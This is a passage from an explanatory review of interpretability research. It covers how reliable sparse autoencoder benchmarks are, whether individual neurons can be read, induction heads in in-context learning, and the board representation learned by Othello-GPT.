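| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every score. The team compared the trained SAE with baselines 30 times for each score, across three model layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. "Match" is too strong a word for many of these results, although the gaps are often small.

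The baselines are also less random than they may sound. Probing depends only on when latents are active, which the frozen-decoder baseline can still learn, so the frozen encoder is the fairer comparison. Since guessing scores 0.5, the frozen encoder achieved (0.64 − 0.5)/(0.72 − 0.5), or about 64%, of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. That is still a lot for latents with random triggers, but much less than the headline result suggests.

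The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on editing, can learn a good deal too. A direction w that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can take the form

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. A latent can therefore turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept the model uses. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, even the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random starting directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given concept. Korznikov and colleagues did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a learned part of at most 0.31. Editing fell only to 0.68 and probing with one latent to 0.64, so much of the performance does survive with directions that stay close to random.

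Interpretability also depended on learning. The soft-frozen SAE scored almost as high as the trained one, but only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen.

A score that random features can match shows neither that an SAE has found real features nor that it has failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". But they conclude that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models, because partly random versions of TopK also scored well there. That conclusion goes too far, since scores that can't detect real features can't show that TopK failed to find them.

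### An audit of the benchmark

A score that can't show that an SAE is good might still rank SAEs correctly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked other SAEs' scores during training, and compared scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

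Two of the tests failed badly. Spurious correlation removal, based on Marks and colleagues' gender experiment, scores how much of a classifier's bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of the artificial data, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test. With 500 latents switched off, scores on a real model fell as training went on. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one category leaves related categories alone. Its scores also fell during training, and at its usual setting they had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE matched the true features.

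Sparse probing did better. On tasks that mixed features the SAE had room for with ones it did not, probing scores correlated with how well the SAE's latents matched the true features, at between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on how many latents the probe used. So probing scores contain information about SAE quality, even though partly random SAEs can score well. But on easier tasks, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe used 16 latents, while the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was a version of probing based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

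Small differences between SAE scores are often noise. For SAEBench's usual probing test with one latent, Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs must reach 0.035 to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' headline gap for probing was 0.03, though they averaged three runs. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design three times each. On several tests, the best variant changed with each round of training, so a developer who ran the comparison once could easily have reported a chance difference as an improvement.

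### Training the same SAE twice

If SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 latents were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both.

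Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They did this once using the latents' directions and once using the weights that activate them, and counted a pair as shared only if it appeared both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For smaller SAEs on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 42% of latents were shared. Even with nine SAEs trained on that model, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

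Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable features, which is a problem for the plan that Marks calls enumerative safety. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activations.

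TopK SAEs had the lowest overlap, while those trained with the penalty that Bricken and colleagues used were more stable. Earlier studies of SAEs trained with that penalty on GPT-2, but with fewer latents, had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Shared starting weights can also make SAEs look more consistent than they are. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection that team used had started from the same random seed.

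*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) found that SAEs reach good scores with much less training data than they need to learn repeatable latents. The study compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With only 5 million tokens, BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B came close to the reference on reconstruction and probing, but only 2.2% of their latents passed Paulo and Belrose's strict matching test. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% passed. On automated interpretability, the SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher than the reference. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that less data may be enough for good reconstruction, but researchers who draw conclusions from individual latents should check whether those latents reappear.

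Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of SAEs on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. They then switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many of the unstable latents responded only to fragments of words or to punctuation.

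Although the individual unstable directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. Two people can similarly draw different but equally valid pairs of axes on the same flat map. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on artificial data, where SAEs reliably found well-separated directions but divided up a crowded two-dimensional plane differently each time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

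They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automated interpretability again gave some of these SAEs high scores, but the share of stable latents collapsed. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which interpretability scores had failed to do. The experiment used only one small model, and the model may not use a latent even if it reappears in every run. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

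## Unreadable neurons: a founding belief re-examined by its author

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believed that most of a network's own neurons were unreadable. If that belief is wrong, much of the work on SAEs addressed a problem researchers could have avoided. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the belief in 2020, argued that it rested on misread evidence. Other studies from 2026 support parts of his argument but don't settle it.

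### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a predecessor of the image classifier that Adebayo's team used to test saliency maps. Many neurons that looked mysterious at first turned out to have a simple explanation. Others were polysemantic, which the team considered a major challenge. The most famous of these, neuron 55 in layer 4e, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

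Part of the evidence came from feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to activate a neuron more strongly. The usual argument, given in AISafety.info's explainer *What are polysemantic neurons?*, is that the program produced images resembling a cat's face, a car or a furry leg, but never an image of something that cats and cars share.

Olah and colleagues also described the original example of superposition. A circuit, meaning a group of connected neurons, detected cars from their wheels, windows and bodies. In the next layer, the car signal spread into neurons that seemed to detect dogs. The team concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of these neurons, and that later neurons could recover it.

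*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) then showed that small networks can store concepts this way. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. We can treat the two neurons' values as coordinates on a plane and give each concept an arrow of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours. We can place "apple" between "dog" and "heart".

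If only "dog" is active, measuring along the dog arrow gives 1. The two neighbouring arrows give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81. A network that subtracts 0.31 from each result and sets negative values to zero will detect only the dog. But if "dog" and "heart" are active together, the sum of their arrows points along the apple arrow. Measuring along "apple" gives 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" give 0.19 each, so the network detects an apple and misses the dog and the heart. Superposition therefore works only for concepts that are rarely active together. Anthropic's toy network used it to store 400 concepts in 30 neurons.

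Elhage and colleagues wrote only that their demonstration suggested superposition might also occur in practice. Two results from 2023 made it look very common. Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron in a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied real language models and found one neuron that responded only to French and another that responded to six unrelated phrases. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, early success at separating such combinations helped attract tens of millions of dollars to the field.

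### Cammarata's new reading

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects the interpretation of the car circuit that he had helped to publish. He says that no later neuron reads the supposed combination of dog neurons. The car circuit was the only circuit of this kind that he and Chris Olah showed, and he knows of no other published example.

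*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes what Cammarata thinks the neurons do. The "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, so they respond to cars as well as dogs. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the jets of water from a fireboat, while round objects reduce its activation.

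On this account, feature visualisation misled researchers. InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, so a program searching for the strongest activation tended to produce dog-like images, whatever the neuron's function. Cammarata's team now constrains the program to activate the network in ways similar to real photographs.

Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's design. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

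In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks turn to superposition when they run out of neurons, this one should have packed unrelated features together. Instead, one neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered circles.

That is good evidence against the idea that networks store unrelated concepts together whenever space runs short. But curves and circles are common in photographs, and superposition only helps when concepts are rare. Compressing a layer that recognises hundreds of rare objects would be a harder test.

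Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things during training, each an extension of an earlier one. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy" and ended up also responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

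### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata's most quoted figure concerns the poles of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. In many recent language models, a neuron computes

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and adds h × w to the running list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer. Here x is the neuron's input, and training sets the weights g, u and w. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign. If the gate gives 4 and the second factor is 2, the neuron adds 8w. If the second factor is −2, it adds −8w. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and they can have different jobs.

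In preliminary results, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. Counting a neuron's two poles separately is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects, but it also raises the share with one main job. A neuron that detected cats on one side and cars on the other would count as two poles with one job each.

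In a footnote, Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one thing or three is partly a matter of taste. His tool had also reported unrelated functions for this neuron because it looked only at earlier words, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. He added a single score mainly because early readers wanted one.

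### Evidence from switching neurons off

An intervention depends less on anyone's idea of a single job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored each neuron's influence on the choice between "are" and "is", kept the top-scoring neurons and fixed the others at their average values. If m is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, then

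faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m for the whole model − m with nothing working)

Suppose the preference is 4.0 in the whole model, 0 with nothing working and 3.8 with only the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4.0 = 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, holding only the circuit's neurons fixed, which should destroy the preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 460,000 in the model, passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

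Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used a weak baseline. Researchers had tested the outputs of each multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead of the neurons inside it, and circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units. They had also scored the units with Integrated Gradients, one of the methods behind saliency maps, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to a method that needs one pass through the model instead of ten, and this closed the rest of the gap.

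Verb agreement is a simple task, and the benchmark uses only four sentence patterns. The team also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for each step, and steering those groups changed the answer. But a small circuit doesn't guarantee that each of its neurons has a single readable function.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed that more directly in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons form many groups called experts and a router sends each word to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by just 2.9%.

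Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. They then switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could repair.

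### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier researchers had asked what makes it active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both of these seemingly unrelated cases, it contributes "John" to the output. An automated description based on the inputs didn't mention the name.

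Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, which may help explain why edits work in so many layers.

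The 1% figure depends on the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a direction inside the model into words. The lens estimates how the direction affects the output at many positions in text, then averages those estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy estimates from some positions corrupt the average, and developed a better version of the lens. The lens could also miss a concept that no single word expresses, so the true rate of mixing might be higher.

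In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap gave neurons the kind of practical test that SAEs had failed. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons need no labels or extra training, so they could be useful when nobody has labelled examples. When good labels are available, a trained classifier is still a better choice for detection than neurons, as it was than SAEs.

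### Random directions, choice of text and labels

Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that the top-activating examples for random directions in BERT shared a pattern as often as those for neurons. If readable descriptions are as easy to write for random directions in Qwen as for its neurons, the neurons' readability is not evidence that they are special.

One reason to expect a different result this time is that the "neurons" in the BERT study were numbers in a layer's output, not hidden units inside an MLP. Each hidden unit goes through its own nonlinear step, which makes the network more likely to learn a specific use for that unit. Nothing comparable ties a concept to a single number in the output. The hundredfold difference that Arora and colleagues found fits this explanation.

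Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. The 95% and 73% figures should be compared with the same kind of baseline. Random text is also easy to rule out, so an overly broad description could still score well.

Bolukbasi's team also showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying unusual ones, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about surprising behaviour, so descriptions that work only on ordinary text would be much less useful to them.

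The choice of model matters too. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary, dense models, and that the gap widens when the router uses fewer experts. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds, and Qwen3-32B is dense, but the companion paper's detailed measurements come from a mixture-of-experts model.

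inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. For each one, the researchers measured how many neurons it must keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
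| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share in Gemma 3 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still far above Goodfire's 7.8%. Goodfire's figure is lower partly because it excludes its model's one shared expert, which processes every token and which the team left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

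Even if every neuron were readable, the model would still be hard to read, because someone would have to make sense of hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token. These numbers don't show that any individual neuron is hard to read. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The researchers had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

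The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. Cammarata's 90% comes from a different model, different tools and a looser standard for what counts as one job than the 2023 score of 0 out of 14, so the two figures don't show improvement on a single scale. Recursive generalisation makes the labels harder to check, because a person can link almost any two things through enough intermediate steps. An illustration in 高's report connects rapeseed flowers to dogs and broccoli. A fair baseline would be how often raters also find a chain between examples mixed from different neurons.

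Goodfire has a commercial stake in the answer as well. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks about acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### The case for superposition

The main argument for superposition, which does not depend on the car circuit, is that most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network that reserved a whole neuron for each would waste much of its capacity. A commenter in *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* finds it more surprising that any neurons match single concepts than that many don't.

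Anthropic tested what happens when a model is less able to use superposition. A forum summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, reports that a new activation function made neurons easier to interpret but hurt performance. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but Anthropic came to believe that this was partly because the step allowed superposition to return through small activations. Goodfire's test suggests that small activations have little effect on the average loss. But if they mainly carry rare facts, removing them could do real damage while barely changing the average loss on ordinary text.

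Readable neurons may even imply superposition elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 neurons, and each adds its own fixed direction to a running list of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another there, so the neurons' outputs must overlap heavily. If most neurons have distinct functions, the list has to hold many more concepts than it has numbers. Even if Cammarata is entirely right about neurons inside the MLPs, researchers would still need some way to separate the concepts in the list.

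Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of concepts that lie at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. Two concepts stored along the diagonals of two neurons would make both neurons look polysemantic, even though each concept could have its own neuron. So the cat-and-car neuron was never strong evidence for superposition, even on the old interpretation.

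Other recent work still finds mixed neurons. *PURE* (2024) separates polysemantic units in ResNets, which are newer image models than InceptionV1, by tracing the circuits behind each response. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva do something similar for neurons in Llama and Gemma, using only the weights. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) describes a group of entangled neurons that language models use for grammar. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that neither neurons nor learned features are fully satisfactory units, because neither kind met the two requirements of explaining the model's activity accurately and keeping the same meaning across different texts.

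Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives the views of three. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

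### What would settle it

The claim about the car circuit is the easiest to check, because InceptionV1 is small and public. If nobody can find a later neuron that recovers "car" from the supposed dog neurons, superposition loses its founding example. One good replacement would greatly strengthen the case for superposition. It would need to show later neurons recovering a concept from a combination of neurons that are otherwise unrelated to it.

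The 90% figure needs a blind test. Raters would first have to agree on what counts as one job. They would then see texts from across the full activation range of neurons, SAE latents and random directions in the same hidden layer, without knowing which was which. The texts should come from several sources, and at least one of the models should be dense. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the claim.

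A high score on that test would establish that neurons are readable one at a time, but not that people can use them to predict what a model will do. As a standard for prediction, testingthewaters proposes that an explanation of the neurons should tell researchers more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

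## Celebrated results that held up, in whole or in part

Most of the results covered so far held up poorly, but a list of failures can't show how often acclaimed results mislead people. Three other well-known findings did better under later tests, although part of each original claim did not hold up. They concern how language models continue repeated text, how a model trained on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board, and how chat models refuse harmful requests.

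### Induction heads

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, and each head has its own rule for choosing which earlier tokens to copy information from. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text has already mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model reads as "the", "D", "urs" and "leys", and has now reached "the Durs" again. Two heads in different layers complete the name:

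1. At every token, the first head stores which token came just before. The earlier "leys" therefore carries a record of "urs".
2. The second head, called the induction head, searches for a record that matches the current token, "urs", and finds the earlier "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which makes the model more likely to write it next.

Induction heads work on any tokens, so researchers can identify them by giving a model a random sequence twice. They also cause predictable mistakes. When models developed these heads, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times.

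Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. By this they meant that a model predicts text better when it has more earlier text to use, which they measured as

gain = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Early in training, the gain jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. A gain of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it. Models with only one layer formed no induction heads and showed little gain, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in different layers.

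The timing could have been a coincidence, so the team changed the architecture to let a single head match on the previous token without help from another layer. One-layer models then showed the gain and deeper models showed it earlier, as expected if induction heads cause it. The team also switched off heads in small models and found that, in those with attention but no multilayer perceptrons, almost all of the gain came from induction heads. They had no such test for their largest models, and they described their evidence for the general hypothesis as "preliminary and indirect".

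### Which heads learn from examples?

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues knew about this meaning but chose a different measure because it was more general, and they expected the two to be correlated on average.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested learning from examples directly. In one task, the prompt labelled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they did not. With ten examples, Llama 3 8B labelled 91.3% of new sequences correctly. Switching off the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads reduced this to 51.5%, about the level of guessing. Switching off random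 heads in the same layers reduced it only to 79.7%.

This looked like strong support for the hypothesis, but *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found another explanation. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". Researchers can extract this representation and add it to the model's activations to make the model perform the task without useful examples.

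Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no attention head ranked in the top 2% both as an induction head and as a function-vector head. But in most models, the leading function-vector heads behaved more like induction heads than at least 90% of heads did. Removing a large group of induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

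Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads, provided they kept the top function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage when they kept the top induction heads. On the original measure, the loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models.

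One of Crosbie and Shutova's experiments might seem to contradict this explanation, but it may have disabled both induction and function vectors. They left the induction heads in place but stopped them from reading tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. Accuracy fell to 58.7%, nearly as far as when they removed the heads. The blocked tokens in these prompts include the example answers, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most important heads for function vectors also concentrate on those answers. The task also favours copying, because the right answer, "Foo" or "Bar", is already in the prompt.

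Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a billion-parameter model while ignoring its predictions wherever an induction head could have supplied the next token, which was 31.7% of the training text. The resulting model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing repeated random sequences. In a control run, ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

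The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require the model to produce the answer itself, such as naming a capital. The two models did about equally well, at 19.5% for the new model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. Some prompts happened to contain the right answer in an example. When they excluded these examples, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's original score came from copying.

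Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and speculated that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. The new results suggest that strong induction heads aren't necessary for learning it. They can't show that a model could learn it without any induction heads, because the new model still developed some weaker ones. The main comparison also used only one training run of each kind.

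Olsson and colleagues had also suggested that some induction heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. Models need these heads for tasks such as translation, and they need ordinary induction heads, which copy exact tokens, to repeat nonsense. With 32 of the ordinary heads switched off, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. The sentence began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B turned a loop in computer code into a shorter equivalent.

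The basic induction-head mechanism has replicated well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with strong induction behaviour in all eight of the small models it examined. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced two small models to chance accuracy on artificial sequences, while removing random heads did little harm. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the other half of the mechanism by removing the heads that store the previous token. As expected, three models almost entirely stopped continuing repeated sequences, but they had continued them only 1% to 5% of the time before the removal. In one of the three, removing random heads also caused much of the same drop.

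However, models often have backups for their induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that removing a model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of its improvement on repeated sequences, depending on the model. The findings that induction heads exist and how they work have held up. The larger claim about their role has held up only in part, because they help models use repetition but explain much less of how larger models learn a task from examples.

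### A board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model trained only to predict sequences can learn about the process that produces them. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, each a series of random legal moves written as a list of squares. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far away, and someone who has only the list of moves must work out what the board looks like.

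The researchers never gave the model the rules or told it there was a board, yet its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version on a set of games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with that move, its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised the games.

The team then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on the trained model, not much better than their 26.7% on a network with random weights. Small nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained model and about 25% on the random one. The team concluded that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

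A nonlinear probe might itself compute part of the board, so the researchers also adjusted the model's activations until the probe read one disc as having changed colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even on positions that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention.

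Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was linear after all. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

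colour = t × m

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A black disc has m = 1 on Black's turn and m = −1 on White's. A linear probe can only weight numbers and add them, so it can't multiply t by m to recover the colour. If researchers train it to predict m instead, the difficulty disappears.

| What the probe reads | Kind of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
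| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The new account also allowed a simpler intervention, in which adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors per position. Later work overturned the claim that the representation was nonlinear but strengthened the evidence that it existed. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers.

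Other researchers have reproduced the result. Baldwin rebuilt the linear probes and the interventions in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024). *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method on seven kinds of model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also supports the hypothesis.

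Garg tested the probes against a baseline that records who played on each square and when, but never changes a disc's colour. This baseline can get much of the board right because many discs still have their original colour. Only a probe's advantage over it is evidence that the model tracks captures. Garg found that the claim holds most strongly for probes that label discs "mine" and "yours".

### A board computed from many local rules

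None of this shows how the model works out the board. A simple program would replay the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. In 2024, a group in a training programme run by Nanda found signs that it instead uses many rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the model moves towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error.

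The group also listed 1,036 arrangements of discs that each make a particular move legal. Single neurons in three of the layers detected about three-quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron usually changed the probability of the corresponding move by only a percentage point or two, although the effect was larger in the last layer. The group's best guess was that the model relies on a collection of independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

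Nanda and colleagues had already found that the model doesn't always compute the whole board before the legal moves. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. But editing the board at that stage still changed the moves as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit.

The local rules are compatible with the board representation, because they may be how the model produces it. A network with a fixed number of layers has to do much of its work in parallel, so even a sensible algorithm could look like many separate checks. But the rules count against the stronger claim that the model has learned the general principle of the game as a person would.

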